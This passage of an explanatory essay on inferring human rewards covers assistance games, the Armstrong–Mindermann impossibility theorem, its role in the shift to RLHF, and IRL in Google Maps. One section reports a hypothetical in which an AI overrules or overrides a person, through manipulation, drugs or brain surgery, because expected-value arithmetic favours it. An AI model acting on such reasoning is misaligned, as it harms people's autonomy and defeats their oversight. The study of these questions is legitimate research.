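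In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and aims for the best average outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. In training, 40 percent of patients had a certain blood pressure. The new patients all take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at that level. The AI's past behaviour is compatible with different beliefs about how the second drug would affect the other 60 percent, so the expected advantage of one treatment over the other could be anything from −0.4 to 0.8. An observer therefore can't rule out either choice.

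The width of that range, 1.2, is twice the share of patients who did not already have that blood pressure. If 90 percent had had it, the width would be only 0.2, and the sign of the advantage might be clear. If the observer knows that something about the environment will change but not how, past behaviour rules out nothing. The range also widens if the agent's beliefs are only approximately right. When Bellot and colleagues allowed the agent's probabilities to be off by up to 0.1, the lower limit fell from −0.4 to −0.55.

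The proofs assume only that the agent has some causal picture of the world and acts on it, so they would also apply to a person who does the same. If someone acts unexpectedly in a new situation, the inferred reward function may be wrong, or it may be right and the observer may have misjudged what the person believes.

### Letting disagreement widen the uncertainty

A second source of evidence can expose a misleading one. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes a woman, also called Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may have mentioned the toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily and give in at weak moments. At least one source is misleading, but the observer doesn't know which.

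Jeon and colleagues multiply the probabilities from different kinds of feedback. Multiplying can go badly wrong when two sources are both overconfident, as these invented figures show.

| What Alice wants | Based on her words | Based on her choices | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | 0.99 | 0.00001 | 0.08 |
| Cake | 0.00001 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Neither | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.83 |

Each source almost completely excludes the other's answer, so the winner is an explanation that both considered unlikely.

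Krasheninnikov and colleagues instead want the observer to consider a wider range of reward functions when two sources of information conflict. Suppose Alice says she wants the shortest flight but has usually booked the cheapest. The options are $1 for nine hours, $2 for five, $6 for two and $9 for one. The range should include both extremes and the compromises between them. If a dollar and an hour matter equally, for example, the five-hour flight is best. The range should also include reward functions that take the weights for some features from one source and the rest from the other. The behaviours that the two sources lead to should be about equally probable. If both sources lead to the same behaviour, most of the range should too, so that a robot doesn't have to ask whether to use soap on the dishes.

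These aims conflict because relying on agreement between the sources gives less protection when both are wrong, as the student's words and choices are. Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose a method that looks for reward functions that would explain behaviour between the two recommendations. It struck a good balance between caution and usefulness, but they tested it only in a toy environment.

An assistant with such a range of reward functions has to act before it has settled every doubt. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that it choose the action a with the highest value of

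Q(s, a) − λ × E[max(Q_R(s, wait) − Q_R(s, a), 0)].

The first term is the expected benefit. The second is how much the action reduces what the assistant could still achieve under each possible reward function R, averaged over those functions, and λ sets its weight. If Alice cares nine times as much about a dollar as about an hour, a non-refundable booking of the $9 flight leaves her 64 units worse off than the $1 flight. If she cares nine times as much about an hour as about a dollar, she loses nothing. If the two cases are equally likely, the average loss is 32, which is a good reason to ask her before paying.

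### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a person and an assistant share one reward function, but at the start only the person knows it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the framework in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The assistant does well only if the person does, so while it is unsure of the reward, it has a reason to watch, ask and accept correction. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that this removes an incentive to deceive, because the assistant's score depends on the true reward and not on approval. For example, it would gain nothing by hiding an error message.

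Suppose an assistant estimates that a plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. The assistant can go ahead, drop the plan, or ask the person and do as they say.

| What the assistant does | Person never misjudges | Person misjudges one plan in five | Person misjudges half of all plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes ahead | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Asks and obeys | 6 | 4 | 1 |
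| Drops the plan | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these stakes, asking is better than going ahead whenever the person's chance of judging the plan correctly is higher than the assistant's confidence in it. An assistant that is 99 percent confident will therefore go ahead unless the person is right more than 99 percent of the time. A false assumption that makes the assistant overconfident also makes it less willing to accept correction.

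The assistant also needs a model of how the person responds, and this model is again an assumption about the planner. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the framework to language-model agents that can ask a user what they meant. Once the designers fix a model of the user, finding the best assistant becomes a planning problem in which only the user's intent is hidden. To make their tests more realistic, the researchers gave the assistant a different user model from the one that generated the simulated user's replies.

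Solving such problems exactly is usually intractable. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of games that an assistant can solve because one action by the person reveals the goal. The person picks an action that is informative as well as useful, and the assistant interprets it that way. This lets the assistant learn from a choice between two actions that serve the task equally well, which it could not do with ordinary inference. The method, which was tested on a simple block-building task, depends on the person choosing actions partly to inform the assistant.

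*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms with which a human and an assistant can learn near-optimal policies through repeated interaction. Each has a separate algorithm to follow, and real people may not follow theirs. For a larger problem, Laidlaw and colleagues built a Minecraft assistant that learned to predict the player's goal and actions separately from deciding what to build. It did much better than an assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

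Spizzirri objects that people may not have a utility function if some of their values are incommensurable, and that an assistance game can represent doubt about which utility function someone has but not about whether they have one.

### When obedience is worse

Asking is less helpful when the person misjudges the same thing every time. Armstrong and Mindermann summarise *Should robots be obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) as arguing that a robot that best served people's preferences would not blindly obey an irrational human. They also cite the paper for the opposite danger, that a wrong model of what someone wants can lead to disastrous decisions with high confidence.

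Both points apply to the student. Suppose that an assistant can impose full days, and that it has narrowed the possibilities to two.

| | Values the paper at 10, overestimates the odds with half days | Values the paper at 2, knows the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Full days | 9 | 1.8 |
| Half days | 5 | 2.6 |

Asking the student doesn't help, because mistaken students and those who know what they are doing both request half days. If p is the probability that the student is mistaken, imposing full days gains 4p and loses 0.8(1 − p) on average. An assistant that maximises expected reward will overrule the student whenever p is above one sixth. At p = 0.2, four out of five of the students it overrules know what they are doing. The average gain is only 0.16, and even that assumes the rewards of the two kinds of student can be compared on one scale.

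Armstrong and Mindermann describe a "darker side" of the argument against obedience in Appendix B of their paper. In their model, an AI can leave a person alone or override them, through manipulation, drugs or brain surgery, so that they perfectly pursue a reward function it chooses. If the person isn't fully rational, the AI gains by making them perfectly maximise the person's own reward function. For the student, that would raise the expected value from 5 to 9.

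An AI may override even a perfectly rational person. Suppose it assigns a 1 percent probability to the idea that whatever the person pursues after the override is what they really want. Left alone, the person scores 10 by their original reward function. The AI can make them pursue something very easy that scores 200 if it is what they really want, and 9 by their original reward function. The expected value of the override is 0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 9 = 10.91, which is more than 10, so the AI goes ahead.

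Armstrong and Mindermann define an override as an action that puts the person in a situation where their behaviour leads to high regret. By this definition, leaving the student to work half days counts as an override and forcing full days on them doesn't. They acknowledge that the definition has no natural zero point and that their formalism doesn't yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination". A designer could add the value of making one's own decisions to the reward function, and if the student valued this at more than 4, the AI would no longer gain by taking over. But the student's choice of schedule doesn't reveal this value, so the designer would have to ask about it or assume it.

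### Checks to run before relying on an inferred reward function

- Repeat the inference with other plausible planners, discount factors and descriptions of the environment, then compare the recommended actions. Different reward numbers don't matter if the recommendations agree. In the traveller's case, recalculating with a factor of 0.90 would expose the reward function with −180 and 200.

- Simulate people with known rewards and a known error, then run the method as if the error didn't exist. Hong and colleagues plotted the mistake in the inferred reward against the size of the error. Regret is a better measure than distance between parameters, and the simulation should leave as many rewards unknown as the real task does.

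- Test the reward function in a changed environment, using tasks for which someone knows the true rewards. Two errors that cancel in the original setting will often stop cancelling when the delays or the layout change.

- Score the predictions that depend on the goal separately from the rest. For the person with the boring task, the useful test is whether they would carry on if the goal on day 100 disappeared.

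- When two sources agree, look for an error that could affect both. For the student, comparing forecasts with results would reveal it.

- Calculate how confident the assistant must be before it overrules someone, and recalculate with a cost for being overruled. If that cost is 1 for the student, the threshold rises from 17 to 38 percent. The assistant should also ask before doing anything it can't undo.

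## Whether the theorem caused the move to feedback

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour can't reveal what people want appeared within a few months of RLHF, but the dates don't fit the idea that the proof led researchers to stop watching people and start asking them. The reasons that researchers gave at the time also mostly concern other problems.

### The order of events

- **2009 to 2012:** Knox and Stone, Akrour and colleagues, and several other groups train simple systems on people's ratings or rankings.
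- **2015:** Christiano publishes his post on the easy goal inference problem.
- **June 2017:** Christiano and colleagues use RLHF to train simulated robots and Atari players.
- **October 2017:** Armstrong posts an informal version of his argument online.
- **December 2017:** Armstrong and Mindermann release the first version of the theorem, under its earlier title.
- **November 2018:** Shah begins *Value Learning*, a series of posts that he finishes in February 2019. In the same month, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, set out a research agenda at DeepMind based on feedback.
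- **December 2018:** Armstrong and Mindermann present the final paper at NeurIPS.
- **September 2019:** *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applies RLHF to language models.

Feedback methods are at least eight years older than the theorem, so the theorem can't have prompted their invention. Christiano and colleagues describe their contribution as scaling up an existing approach.

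The idea behind the theorem could still have contributed to the move to feedback before anyone proved it. Christiano had made the argument informally in 2015, and two years later he was the first author of the RLHF paper. But in his 2015 post he still called inferring preferences from what users say and do "a particularly promising angle on the AI safety problem", and advised people working on IRL to pay more attention to modelling mistakes. His doubts may have influenced his choice of project, but the 2017 paper gives other reasons for it.

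### The reasons researchers gave

Christiano and colleagues accept that IRL can extract a reward function when someone can demonstrate the task, but they object that people can't demonstrate everything. A person would struggle, for example, to control a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's. They wanted a method that works when people can only recognise good behaviour, that non-experts can use, that scales to large problems, and that needs little human time.

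None of these reasons depends on human irrationality. A perfectly rational person would have the same trouble moving the robot's joints. Christiano and colleagues also saw their method as related to IRL, and described it as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in which the person can act only by stating preferences.

The DeepMind agenda does cite the theorem when discussing the first of two shortcomings of IRL, that behaviour alone doesn't identify a reward function. Leike and colleagues accept that assumptions about the person's rationality can help, but cite Armstrong and Mindermann for the claim that the problem is impossible to solve "in full generality". The second shortcoming is that IRL assumes people act to get what they want directly, even when this is a poor way to communicate it. For example, saying that you want coffee at eight every morning is much easier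 than making it at eight for several days for a machine to observe.

Their main argument for feedback is instead that, for many tasks, it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. A judge can then train a system to do things the judge can't, as with the backflip. This argument would favour feedback even if people never made mistakes.

The theorem is also a weak reason to prefer feedback to IRL, because giving a label is an action too, and inferring values from it requires its own assumption about the planner. Leike and colleagues assume that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and support this by pointing out that most people can learn the intentions of others. But people rely on shared normative assumptions to do this, and switching from demonstrations to comparisons doesn't supply them.

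### Shah's change of mind

The clearest link between the theorem and feedback is in Shah's posts. The series *Value Learning* opens with "ambitious value learning", the attempt to give an AI the correct utility function, and includes posts by Christiano and Armstrong. By the end of the series, Shah regarded the impossibility of inferring values without assumptions as a major obstacle to this project. He named two others: the damage a misspecified model can do, and the difficulty of describing good behaviour in every possible environment with a single utility function. He argued that an AI would need continuing information from people to keep behaving well.

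He did not think this escaped the theorem. In his view, every proposal for aligning AI has to assume something about how to interpret the feedback it uses. He also kept working on IRL and published his experiment on learning human biases later in 2019.

In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan (2020), Shah said he had taken up the subject because he thought any superintelligent system would behave like a utility maximiser, so people could influence only its utility function. IRL seemed a natural way to find the right one. By 2020 he no longer accepted this argument, which had been much of his reason for depending on IRL, so he gave the subject a smaller role.

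Shah and Filan also discussed an AI asked to design a city. Shah said that watching one person would reveal very little about what makes a good city. He expected the AI to read about city design, study the work of earlier city designers, survey the future residents and check its plans with the user. Filan suggested that inferring goals from people's attempts at the task might make up a fifth of this work, and Shah said he had imagined much less. This shortage of information would remain even if the AI knew how the person's values produce their behavior.

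Shah took the theorem seriously. He told Filan his experiments had shown that "the impossibility result, it really does affect things". His remedy at the time was to add an assumption about the person's rationality. This is good evidence that the theorem influenced how he thought about IRL, but weaker evidence that it made him leave it.

### Reviews and citations

The three NeurIPS reviewers of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper disagreed about its importance. One doubted it would have much impact, because it offered few solutions and researchers already knew that reward functions are ambiguous. This reviewer added that existing methods still perform well enough and come with some guarantees. Another rated its significance as excellent and read it as a theoretical reason for more work on modelling human irrationality. The third thought it would open up research into normative assumptions. None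 suggested giving up IRL or collecting ratings instead.

This matches what Armstrong and Mindermann had asked for. In the first version of their paper, they say that IRL methods can do well on many well-specified problems, and they sketch some normative assumptions as a starting point for further research.

The Future of Humanity Institute, where Armstrong worked, announced the paper in similar terms, as an extension of value learning to the case where an AI must also learn a person's biases. But the institute overstated one result when it said Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that an AI favouring simple hypotheses would settle on simpler but incorrect ones. In the final paper, this is only a conjecture. Someone who read only the announcement could have become more pessimistic about IRL than the proofs justify.

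Later papers have used the theorem in several ways. The table covers six that bear on inferring what people want.

| Paper | Evidence about the person | Use of the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues, 2018 | Behaviour | To help explain why learning beliefs and rewards together worked poorly |
| Leike and colleagues, 2018 | Mainly feedback | As part of one of two objections to IRL |
| Shah and colleagues, 2019 | Behaviour | As a reason to add assumptions |
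| Lang and colleagues, 2024 | Feedback | To treat preference statements as human actions |
| Schwarzer and colleagues, 2025 | Behaviour, with some known rewards | As a reason to assume or learn a model of how people behave |
| Kim and colleagues, 2026 | Behaviour | As a reason to assume that people plan only a few steps ahead |

Four of the six papers continue to infer rewards from behaviour, and only Leike and colleagues use the theorem to argue for another approach. Six papers are too few to represent everyone who has cited the theorem, but they show that researchers could accept it and carry on with IRL. Several of the 2026 papers on learners and imperfect demonstrators do the same.

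### Google Maps

IRL has also reached a very large number of users through Google Maps, the application Rawat and Rust single out for its size. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 360 million parameters that covers a road network with about 200 million states. Each state is a road segment, and each action is a turn onto the next one.

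An inferred reward function has a practical advantage here over a copied policy, which would need different instructions for every destination. The reward for a road segment can stay the same wherever the driver is going. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) explains that Google calculates the rewards once and stores them, then uses a fast search to find the best route between any two points.

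The reported 16 to 24 percent improvement in "route quality" is a relative increase in how often the suggested route exactly matched the one a person took. For driving, the match rate rose from 42.8 percent with the previous hand-tuned method to 49.6 percent, a gain of about 16 percent. The gain for scooters and other two-wheelers was 24 percent. Matching people's routes doesn't show whether they chose well. If everyone in a town avoided a fast road out of habit, a model that also avoided it would get a perfect score.

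The trips came from people who had navigation switched on. Some of them were presumably following the app's directions, so the model may have partly learned Google's earlier advice.

The project used normative assumptions, though nobody called them that. Barnes and colleagues required every road segment to have a reward of zero or less, so driving is never rewarding in itself and the trip ends at the destination. This excludes the negated reward function, under which people would want to drive forever. They also removed trips that contained loops or were unusually long, which may have excluded people who like long scenic detours. Even after this filtering, they expected the model to learn some rewards that don't reflect what people really want.

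They compared several models of how drivers plan. The next table shows results for nine metropolitan areas. The four IRL methods used the same type of reward model.

| Method | Suggested routes that exactly matched (%) |
|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3 |
| Fastest route with hand-set penalties | 42.7 |
| IRL, assuming drivers take the best route | 46.8 |
| IRL, assuming noisy choices based on the best route after each turn | 49.9 |
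| IRL, assuming noisy choices based on all possible routes | 50.1 |
| IRL, assuming drivers consider all routes nearby and only the best route further on | 50.3 |

Allowing for noise helped, but the exact form of the noise hardly mattered. These results are consistent with Christiano's earlier claim that a simple error model is good enough in some domains, such as driving from one place to another.

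The task is forgiving for several reasons. Drivers enter their destination, which is their main goal, so the model only has to infer trade-offs, such as between a shorter journey and a better road surface. Drivers make these trade-offs often and soon find out how long a route takes, so they should correct many of their large errors. A bad suggestion usually adds a few minutes to the journey, and the driver can ignore it.

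Since the app only has to suggest the routes that people take, its rewards don't need to represent preferences. On one road in Nottingham, Google's data marked the direct route as private property because of a gate, so the app sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The gate was almost never closed, and drivers regularly went through. The model learned to give the gated segment a large positive reward, which corrected the suggestion. The reward made up for an error in the map, so an assistant would be wrong to treat it as a liking for gates and look for other gated roads.

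Feedback would be less convenient for this task. People produce demonstrations every time they drive, without extra effort, whereas judging a route requires knowing something about the alternatives. The backflip is the opposite case, since people can judge one but can't perform it. Researchers can therefore choose between IRL and feedback based on which evidence is easier to collect and more informative, without taking a position on the theorem.

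### How much influence the evidence supports

The theorem probably had a modest influence, mostly on researchers who hoped to infer a person's values as a whole. It gave them a precise reason to state their assumptions about human error, and it gave Leike and colleagues a supporting argument for feedback. The practical reasons would have made feedback attractive even without the theorem.

Published reasons may be incomplete, because authors choose the arguments they expect to persuade readers. Christiano's case is the hardest to judge. He knew the informal argument before he worked on RLHF, and only his own account or planning documents from the time could show how much it mattered to him. Similar evidence from others who left IRL between 2017 and 2019 would help, particularly if they could say when they first heard of the theorem.

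A survey of every paper that cites the theorem would show how common each use is. Yearly counts of IRL and RLHF papers would show how large the move was, but they couldn't separate the theorem's effect from the appeal of RLHF's good results. A better test would compare researchers working on IRL in 2017 who later cited the theorem with those who didn't. If the theorem contributed to the move, those who cited it should have switched to feedback sooner or more often. Even then, the difference could arise because researchers who already doubted IRL were more likely to cite the theorem.
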